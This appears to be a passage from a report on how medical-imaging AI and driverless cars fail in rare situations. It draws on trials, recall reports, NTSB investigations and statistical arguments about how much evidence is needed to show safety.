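A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the software and compares their outcomes. This is the best way to measure harm, because it includes how doctors use the software's output, but rare diseases require enormous trials. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and doctors miss 10% of cases on their own and 40% with the software. A trial with 50,000 people in each arm would record about 5 misses without the software and 20 with it, a clear difference. If the disease affected 1 person in 50,000, each arm would have about one case, too few to compare the miss rates.

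In a prospective accuracy study, researchers run the software on new patients' images and compare its output with the results of a more reliable test, such as a biopsy. They can pool rare cases from many hospitals to measure sensitivity. But the study doesn't show whether a doctor caught the software's misses or whether the patients came to harm.

An adverse-event database collects reports of injuries and malfunctions wherever a product is used, so it can reveal a failure too rare for any trial to detect. However, someone first has to notice the failure, connect it to the software and report it.

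### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

Mammography has some of the strongest trial evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, which randomised 105,934 women in Sweden. In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. Radiologists in this arm could see what the software had detected.

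The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some were missed at screening and others grew afterwards.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
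| Interval cancers of non-luminal A type | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Non-luminal A cancers tend to be more aggressive. They include luminal B, triple-negative and some HER2-positive tumours (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Gommers and colleagues report the counts without a statistical test. A rough calculation from 43 and 59 cases gives a ratio of 0.73 with a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 1.08, so the difference could be due to chance. These cancers are also not rare, making up more than half of the interval cancers in each arm.

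MASAI was too small to detect even a large effect on a rare tumour type. Suppose one type caused 5 interval cancers in the control arm and 10 in the AI arm. If AI had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, a trial would need about 23 cases in the control arm, which means almost 500,000 women in total. England is starting a screening trial with nearly 700,000 women (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026), which could be large enough if half of them are screened with AI and the researchers count interval cancers by type.

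The higher sensitivity in MASAI came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The difference is about 75 cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the extra cancers might have caused symptoms only after the two years of follow-up, or never.

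The trial also can't separate the software's misses from the radiologists'. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, comes closer by running two versions of the same software on past mammograms. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or could not yet see, the share was 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer one. The update therefore helped only with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

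### Retinal screening for diabetic eye disease

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The researchers made the study large enough to get a precise result for proliferative retinopathy, the rarest and most serious grade, which was present in about 1% of visits.

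| Grade | Visits | Sensitivity of the eight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, with damage to the macula (central retina) | 18,620 | 79.5–98.3% |
| Moderate to severe | 3,881 | 96.7–99.8% |
| Proliferative, all cases | 1,978 | 95.8–99.5% |
| Proliferative, with damage to the macula | 1,152 | 98.2–100% |
| Proliferative, without damage to the macula | 826 | 92.5–98.9% |

The systems had the most trouble with the most common grade in the table, which is also the mildest. This is good evidence that medical products do not always do worst on the rarest category. But all eight systems were less sensitive to proliferative disease when the macula was undamaged. The overall figure for proliferative disease does not show this weakness, much as the overall figure for pneumothorax did not show the worse performance on patients without chest drains.

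Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did at least as well as the human graders who look at the images first. For proliferative disease, this depends on the measure. The graders judged that 95.8% of these cases needed referral, and recorded at least some retinopathy in 98.4%. The second figure is the closer comparison, because a positive result from the software means only that it detected some retinopathy or couldn't assess the image. Only three of the eight systems beat 98.4%. However, the comparison favours the graders, because senior staff recheck only 10% of the images that the first grader calls clear.

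The results may also be better than the whole market would achieve. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies, and suggest that some of those that declined may have feared poor results. In some products, high sensitivity also came with many false positives. The system that caught 99.5% of proliferative cases flagged 61.4% of visits with no sign of retinopathy.

Diseases that a system wasn't designed to detect are a more serious gap. In *AI in the Shadows*, Das, Chawla and colleagues (2025) tested Medios AI on 98 cancer patients in New Delhi. The system screens for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. It missed all five cases of optic atrophy, a loss of nerve fibres that can result from a tumour pressing on the optic nerve. It also labelled all eight cases of leukaemic retinopathy (bleeding and other damage caused by leukaemia) as diabetic retinopathy.

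These two errors have different consequences. A leukaemia patient with the wrong label would still be referred to an eye doctor, who could correct it, while a patient with optic atrophy might be sent home. With only five cases, the software's true sensitivity to optic atrophy could be as high as 45%. But the software has no output for the condition, so more training images of its three target diseases would probably not help.

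Screening for diabetic retinopathy often finds other eye diseases. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* reports that 11.5% of 10,540 usable exams in an American programme showed a finding not specific to diabetes, while 1.0% showed proliferative retinopathy. *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that, at a São Paulo shelter, a specialist found abnormalities in 70 of 76 eyes but no diabetic retinopathy in any eye with a readable image.

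Not all of these findings need urgent care, and software may flag some of them by accident. *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy (DR)*, from New Zealand, reports that the system flagged three patients with a blocked retinal vein as having significant retinopathy. The paper also cites an analysis in which only three non-diabetic conditions were important enough to look for routinely in diabetic screening.

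### Skin lesions after deployment

DERM, made by Skin Analytics, sorts photographs of suspicious skin lesions in the UK's National Health Service. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) report a sensitivity of 95% to 100% for melanoma, based on 8,571 lesions of all kinds with confirmed outcomes. Several of them work for Skin Analytics. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out in a commentary that the company changed the algorithm partway through the study, so the results describe two versions. In their *Response* (2024), Thomas and colleagues acknowledge growing evidence that medical AI can perform worse in real use than in trials.

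*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung et al., 2026) studied the first 1,230 lesions that the AI system DERM assessed at a hospital in north-west England. Among lesions that were later biopsied, DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists. These percentages work out to 7 of 148 cancers missed by DERM, while the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was wrong for 17.

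That comparison is unfair to the dermatologists, since they were suspicious enough to order a biopsy in all 17 cases. Neither figure includes cancers in patients who were not biopsied, so the true sensitivities could be lower. DERM's specificity on the same lesions was 21%, compared with 61% for the dermatologists.

If nobody checked the software's output, the most worrying of the seven misses would be an invasive melanoma that DERM labelled as sun damage (actinic keratosis) and a squamous cell carcinoma that it labelled benign. The other five were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread.

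The study provides almost no evidence about the rarest skin cancers. DERM's possible outputs include melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma, but not, for example, Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive cancer. DERM could still label such a tumour as another cancer, and the patient would then see a dermatologist. The hospital also excludes lesions on the palms, soles and genitals from AI assessment. This is a sensible way to handle unusual cases if staff apply the rule reliably, but it means the sensitivity figures don't cover melanomas in those places.

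### Chest X-ray tools, finding by finding

*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two unnamed commercial products on 1,707 X-rays from a Turkish hospital. The study used CT scans to confirm each finding and counted only findings that a radiologist could also see on the X-ray.

| Finding | Visible cases | Sensitivity, vendor A | Sensitivity, vendor B |
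|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease, such as pneumonia | 1,157 | 63% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 482 | 84% | 61% |
| Nodule | 195 | 71% | 50% |
| Fracture | 127 | 76% | 28% |
| Pneumothorax | 20 | 60% | 85% |

Vendor B missed 91 of the 127 visible fractures, so a product on the market can miss most cases of a finding. But neither product's sensitivity simply follows how common a finding is. Vendor B reports training on about 4 million X-rays and vendor A on more than 300,000, yet vendor A did better on three of the five findings. These totals don't separate out the images that showed fractures. Vendor B may also use a stricter threshold for fractures, since it raised 7 false alarms for them and vendor A raised 18.

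For pneumothorax, vendor B had the opposite problem, with 383 false alarms and 17 correct detections. Vendor A had 20 false alarms and 12 correct detections. Because there were only 20 cases, the 95% intervals for sensitivity are wide (39% to 78% for A and 64% to 95% for B), and the difference in sensitivity between the products was not statistically significant.

Other products do better on fractures. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a study of 784 emergency patients, both the software and a trainee radiologist detected all fractures and pneumothoraces. The software found only 60% of pleural effusions and the trainee 67%. A hospital therefore can't assume one company's results apply to another's product.

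Ordinary samples contain too few cases of the rarest findings to test a model on them. For example, the 500 consecutive X-rays in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* included no detected case of free air in the abdomen, which can be a sign of a burst bowel.

### Whether human readers catch the misses

A human reader is most useful as a backstop for software when the two have trouble with different cases. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compared two radiologists with two commercial systems on CT scans of 102 patients with lung nodules or masses. The radiologists found 90% to 94% of the lesions, and the systems found 80% to 89%. The radiologists had more trouble with faint, hazy nodules, while the software had more trouble with large, oddly shaped masses and lesions near the centre of the chest.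 Large masses are usually easy for a person to see, so a radiologist would probably catch many of those misses.

Earnshaw and colleagues studied a safeguard in actual use, in which dermatologists remotely reviewed lesions after DERM had suggested a diagnosis and before patients could be discharged. The dermatologists reviewed 311 lesions and called 80 patients in for an appointment. Biopsies found four cancers that DERM had labelled benign, or one extra cancer for every 78 reviews and every 20 appointments. The study did not follow up the 231 patients who were discharged, so it doesn't show how many cancers the reviewers missed.

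These reviewers were specifically assigned to check the software, but readers who use AI suggestions while making their own diagnosis may be misled by them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

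An effect of that size could make a doctor with software worse than a doctor alone. Suppose a doctor misses 20% of cases of a rare disease without help, and the software misses 40%. If their errors are independent and the doctor accepts every correct alarm, together they miss 8% (20% of 40%). But if the doctor's own miss rate rises to 60% whenever the software finds nothing, together they miss 24% (60% of 40%), more than the doctor would miss alone.

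Earnshaw and colleagues worry about this kind of influence because DERM's exact diagnosis matched the biopsy only 28.6% of the time. They suggest that the software tell doctors only whether a lesion looks malignant, premalignant or benign.

### Adverse-event reports and regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA warns against using the database to calculate how often events occur, because many go unreported and the database doesn't record how many patients a device was used on.

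Missed rare diseases are especially unlikely to appear in reports of problems with a product. A crash or a result attached to the wrong patient is obvious, but a doctor who later finds a tumour that the software missed would have to check the old scan and the software's output to discover the error. Even then, the doctor might blame the radiologist who signed the report, or consider the miss normal for a product with 90% sensitivity. A small number of problem reports is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe for patients with rare conditions.

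Recall records have a similar limitation. Companies recall or correct devices that are defective or violate regulations, but a device that misses a rare disease may be performing as its label describes.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that companies test on data representative of the intended patients and report performance for relevant subgroups. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, counts most diagnostic image software as high-risk and requires the data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" for their purpose. Neither document sets a minimum sensitivity for rare conditions or a minimum number of rare cases in a test.

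Rare diseases are rare in a representative sample too, so representative data alone won't solve class imbalance. Rudnicka and colleagues' approach, which bases the size of the test on the rarest outcome, suits these diseases better.

### Comparison with care without the software

A product that misses rare diseases may still improve care, because doctors miss them too and some patients see no doctor. In the study of 500 chest X-rays, the software detected 96.9% of all findings, while two young radiologists detected 80.6% and 82.9%. Its specificity was much lower, at 63.9% compared with their 93.2% and 95.5%, so part of its advantage comes from flagging more. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the PRAIM study followed 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. PRAIM was not randomised, so other differences between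 the groups could have contributed.

Software can also reach people who would otherwise go untested. Optometry Times reports in *Study explores use of autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease* that the share of diabetic patients who had an annual eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at Johns Hopkins clinics that adopted a retinal AI system than at other clinics. The founder of the company that makes the system co-wrote the study. Even mediocre software is an improvement for a patient who would have had no test, but a patient who is tested by software instead of seeing an eye doctor might lose the chance of having an unrelated disease found.

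Average results can therefore improve while results for a small group get worse. Suppose a screening programme sees 600 people with a common cancer and 10 with a rare one. Software raises sensitivity from 74% to 80% for the common cancer and lowers it from 70% to 40% for the rare one. The programme finds 36 more common cancers and 3 fewer rare ones, so the software does more good than harm unless missing a rare cancer is more than 12 times as bad as missing a common one. A trial that counted all cancers together would record only the net gain of 33. Researchers would have to count the rare cancer separately to find the three lost cases, and a programme of this size would have too few cases to distinguish the loss from chance.

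## Crash investigations, recalls and fleet records in automated driving

Public records of automated driving describe crashes and traffic violations in many unusual situations, which people often call "long-tail" events. Class imbalance does not necessarily cause these failures. Scarce training images are a plausible cause when a car's detector misses or mislabels an object. The failure can also come later, when other software predicts where the object will go and plans a response, or when a human supervisor makes a mistake.

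Most of these records come from two American agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes independently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes recall reports, which the companies write. For a driverless fleet, a recall is usually a software update, and the company has often installed it before filing the report.

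### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car running automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
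|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

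The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her as one. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, which would have shown her moving sideways across the road. Without that record, it relied on the label to predict her path. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane and treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, so it didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

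The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Even with Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, it could have stopped in about 42 metres.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid a collision within those limits. The software then withheld braking for a full second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

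Two backstops also failed. Uber's set-up turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking system whenever the automated software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The operator had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors.

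The NTSB attributed the changing labels to the software's design, which did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not mention training data in its probable cause or contributing factors. Hidden stratification could also explain the changes, because pedestrians are common in driving data but pedestrians pushing bicycles are a rarer subgroup. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's position history when its label changes. This makes predictions less dependent on the label and requires no new training images.

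### Recalls after collisions with unusual objects

Four recalls followed collisions between driverless taxis and objects or vehicles in unusual positions. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, filed the first, and Waymo, owned by Alphabet, filed the other three.

| Object | Vehicles recalled | Collisions | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | 300 | 1 | Prediction |
| Towed pickup truck | 444 | 2 | Prediction |
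| Utility pole | 672 | 1 | Estimate of the damage from hitting the object, and the map |
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 | Detection or response |

In March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco crashed into an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out in front of it, but the rear section then hid the front one. Cruise explains in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that the software assumed the hidden front section was still moving forward and the rear would follow it. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. The detector had recognised the bus, so a higher detection score for buses would not have prevented this crash.

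In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards, at an angle that made the pickup stick out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's movement and hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo calls such encounters "exceptionally rare". The second collision shows why a fleet's errors aren't independent. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake, whereas two human drivers might respond differently to the same sight.

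The utility pole stood in a Phoenix alley, within the area where cars could drive. Poles are common, but few stand in the roadway. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision could happen only if the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", the map lacked a hard road edge beside it, and the pole was in the car's intended path with nothing else nearby for the car to avoid. The low score is an error in interpreting an object, and more training examples of poles in roadways might have corrected it. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

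Collisions with gates and chains are the best candidate for a problem with rare classes. A chain across a driveway is thin, and a detector that has seen few chains could easily overlook one. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. None caused injuries. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the object or to how it responded, but doesn't say how many belong to each group.

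All four reports mark the description of the cause as "not reported", so the lack of any mention of training data is only weak evidence that data played no part in the crashes. Companies often train prediction software on recorded driving too, and those recordings may include few articulated buses or badly towed trucks. However, Cruise traced its fault to a software release in January 2023, about ten weeks before the crash. This suggests that a software change caused the fault, although the change could have included a newly trained model.

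### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes children getting off the bus. The agency learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. It thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, since Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week.

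More reports came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. By late November, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and asked the company to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that Waymo refused to suspend service and said a recent update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

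Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It explains in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car stopping for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. A car has to recognise a school bus before it can yield to one, so the error was in prediction and planning.

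Waymo finished installing a correction on November 17. It counted no collisions related to the fault and 12 citations, all between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, its cars drove about 14 million miles in that period, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation.

The August release probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of passing stopped buses, which suggests that some cars had passed them before the release. Violations also continued after the correction. Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

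The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one incident after the correction that had a different cause. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

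A perception failure alone does not easily explain this incident. The car stopped and its software sent a worker the right question, so the software had evidently identified the vehicle as a possible school bus. The uncertainty signal worked, but the worker gave the wrong answer, for reasons the NTSB has not yet explained. Perception may still have contributed, since software that recognised the lights and stop arms with more confidence might not have needed the worker's help. If the images sent to Michigan were unclear, the same poor view could have caused both the software's uncertainty and the worker's mistake.

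On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after November 17, 2025, but its public summary gives no total. The agency also said it still had to identify what caused the later incidents.

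The correction could have reduced the violation rate even if most incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the later period lasted almost a year. For example, if there had been 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next twelve, 60% would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 75%. NHTSA's finding shows that the problem continued, but not whether it became rarer.

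Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is consistent with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents were between November and March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it, and few school buses run during the summer. A stronger reply would give the number of stopped school buses Waymo's cars had encountered since March and how many they had passed.

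### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo calculates that its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers do. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports the company's figures as 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. It also says that independent analyses by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and Understanding AI, a newsletter, support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Rivers (2026) repeats a newer company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

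The most obvious criticism is that Waymo produces the comparison itself. It knows where and when its cars drove, and it chooses the human drivers to compare them with. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so the human rate for those has to be estimated, although this is less of a problem for serious injuries. The comparison also has to account for the roads each group uses, because crash rates differ between city streets and freeways.

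The average human driver is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries would be avoided if robotaxis replaced a random sample of today's driving. One objection is that this standard is too low, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Waymo's advantage would probably be smaller in a comparison with sober people in new cars.

These criticisms could change the size of the advantage, but only a large error would reverse it. If human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 9, the human rate would have to be overestimated about elevenfold for the two to be equally safe.

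A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one rare situation, just as a model can have high overall accuracy and miss most cases of a rare class.

Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, one of which involves a stopped school bus. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has 92% fewer crashes in every other situation, or about 80, but ten times as many around stopped school buses, or 10. Its total is about 90, which is still 91% fewer than human drivers. Replacing the human drivers would prevent about 910 injury crashes overall but cause nine more around stopped school buses.

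Waymo's school-bus violations don't affect its injury statistics, because none of them injured anyone. The absence of injuries could mean the risk is small, and Waymo notes that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the buses. It could also mean that too few children have crossed at the wrong moment for a collision to occur. In one Austin incident, according to the school district's letter, a student was still in the road when the car drove past.

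Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The collision does not by itself show that the detector missed the child, since a car can detect someone and still be unable to stop in time.

### How many miles are enough?

By the rule of three, a fleet that drives $n$ miles without a death has a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ deaths per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive

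$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show that its rate was no higher. For 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, that would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, enough for roughly 96 deaths at the human rate.

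Uber had far less evidence than this in Tempe. Its test cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. With no deaths, that mileage supports an upper bound of one death per 187,000 miles, about 500 times the human rate.

Waymo's fleet is much larger. At two million miles a week, it would cover 275 million miles in about 2.6 years and 8.8 billion in about 85. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. Waymo can therefore already make fairly strong claims about injuries, but its record on deaths is much less certain.

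These calculations assume that the software stays the same. But companies update it often, and the articulated-bus fault and the first school-bus fault each came with a new release. Miles driven with an earlier version are still useful evidence because most of the software may be unchanged, but they can't reveal faults introduced later.

Showing that cars are safe in one rare situation can take much longer. A company that wants to show that its cars fail in fewer than 0.1% of encounters needs 3,000 encounters without a failure. The table assumes a fleet that drives two million miles a week; the encounter rates are invented.

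| Situation | Miles per encounter | Miles required | Time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | 10,000 | 30 million | 15 weeks |
| Truck towed backwards at an angle | 10 million | 30 billion | 288 years |

A large fleet could collect the evidence for school buses within a school year, but the company would have to stage encounters with the towed truck on a test track or simulate them. Both methods require someone to have thought of the situation first, and a simulation may not reproduce what caused the real car's error.

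### Fixing rare hazards one at a time

Developers usually respond to an incident by correcting the software for that situation. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may not make a car safe enough. If there are a huge number of hazards, each extremely rare, fixing the ones that have already occurred hardly changes the chance of meeting a new one.

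To put the argument in numbers, suppose there are $N$ kinds of hazard, each occurring at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and the developer fixes each kind perfectly the first time it occurs. After $m$ miles, the expected rate of remaining hazards is

$$N\lambda e^{-\lambda m}.$$

Two fleets can start with the same overall rate and have very different prospects:

| | Few kinds of hazard | Many kinds of hazard |
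|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 10 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Any hazard occurs, at first, once per | 100,000 miles | 100,000 miles |
| Kinds fixed after 100 million miles | 100 | 995 |
| Any unfixed hazard then occurs once per | 2.2 billion miles | 101,000 miles |

The second developer makes ten times as many fixes and reduces the hazard rate by only 1%.

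A developer can use a standard statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate, to estimate which of the two fleets its own resembles. The probability that the next event will be of a new kind is about equal to the share of past events that were the only one of their kind. In the second fleet, about 990 of the first 1,000 events would be one of a kind, so the next event would have about a 99% chance of being new. These single events play the same role as the subpopulations in Feldman's theory of memorisation that appear only once in the training data.

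The estimate depends on what counts as one kind. A pickup towed backwards at an angle could be a kind of its own, or one example of a vehicle that isn't moving in the direction it faces. A fix for the broader category removes many hazards at once. Uber's decision to keep position histories is one such fix, because it helps with any object whose label keeps changing. Slowing down near anything unfamiliar is even broader, though it may produce many false alarms. Koopman's argument is strongest when fixes are narrow, and no public data show how far the fixes at Waymo or its competitors generalise.

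Waymo's low injury rate is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. If unfixed hazards were both very common and usually dangerous, the fleet would presumably have serious crashes more often. But the rate is compatible with many unfixed hazards that cause little harm on average and great harm occasionally.

Waymo's recalls in 2026 suggest that fixes for known situations don't always work. In June, it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) about cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones. In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On the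 same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another because its cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals.

Construction zones and stopped school buses are known hazards, so they aren't examples of Koopman's endless supply of unknown ones. His argument is pessimistic even though it assumes that every fix works perfectly, and these cases suggest that fixes don't always work.

They also don't show that the detectors missed rare objects. Detectors scored poorly on police officers in the nuScenes tests of rare road objects, so weak detection could have contributed to the hand-signal problem. But a car that stops and then moves off too soon may have recognised the officer and misunderstood the gesture. In May, Waymo reported a clearer case of cars detecting a hazard but responding inadequately in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, its cars could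 detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when every component works as designed, a subject it calls the "safety of the intended functionality". One example is software that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle even though the camera is working. Faults such as a broken camera fall under a different standard, ISO 26262.

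ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. For known hazards, developers identify the conditions that trigger them, change the design or restrict where the car can drive, and test the result. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways is one such restriction.

Unknown hazards can't be tested individually, so the standard requires developers to search for them, for example by driving long distances on public roads and simulating many combinations of conditions. They must then argue that the remaining risk is below a limit they have set and justified. After release, they must keep monitoring the cars to identify new hazards.

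The standard does not set a universal limit on the remaining risk or a minimum number of test miles, and it does not require developers to prove that no unknown hazards exist, which would be impossible. A developer could use crash-free miles to support its argument, but they are limited evidence. By the rule of three, a hazard that its vehicles did not meet in 100 million miles could still occur as often as once every 33 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would then meet it about three times a year.
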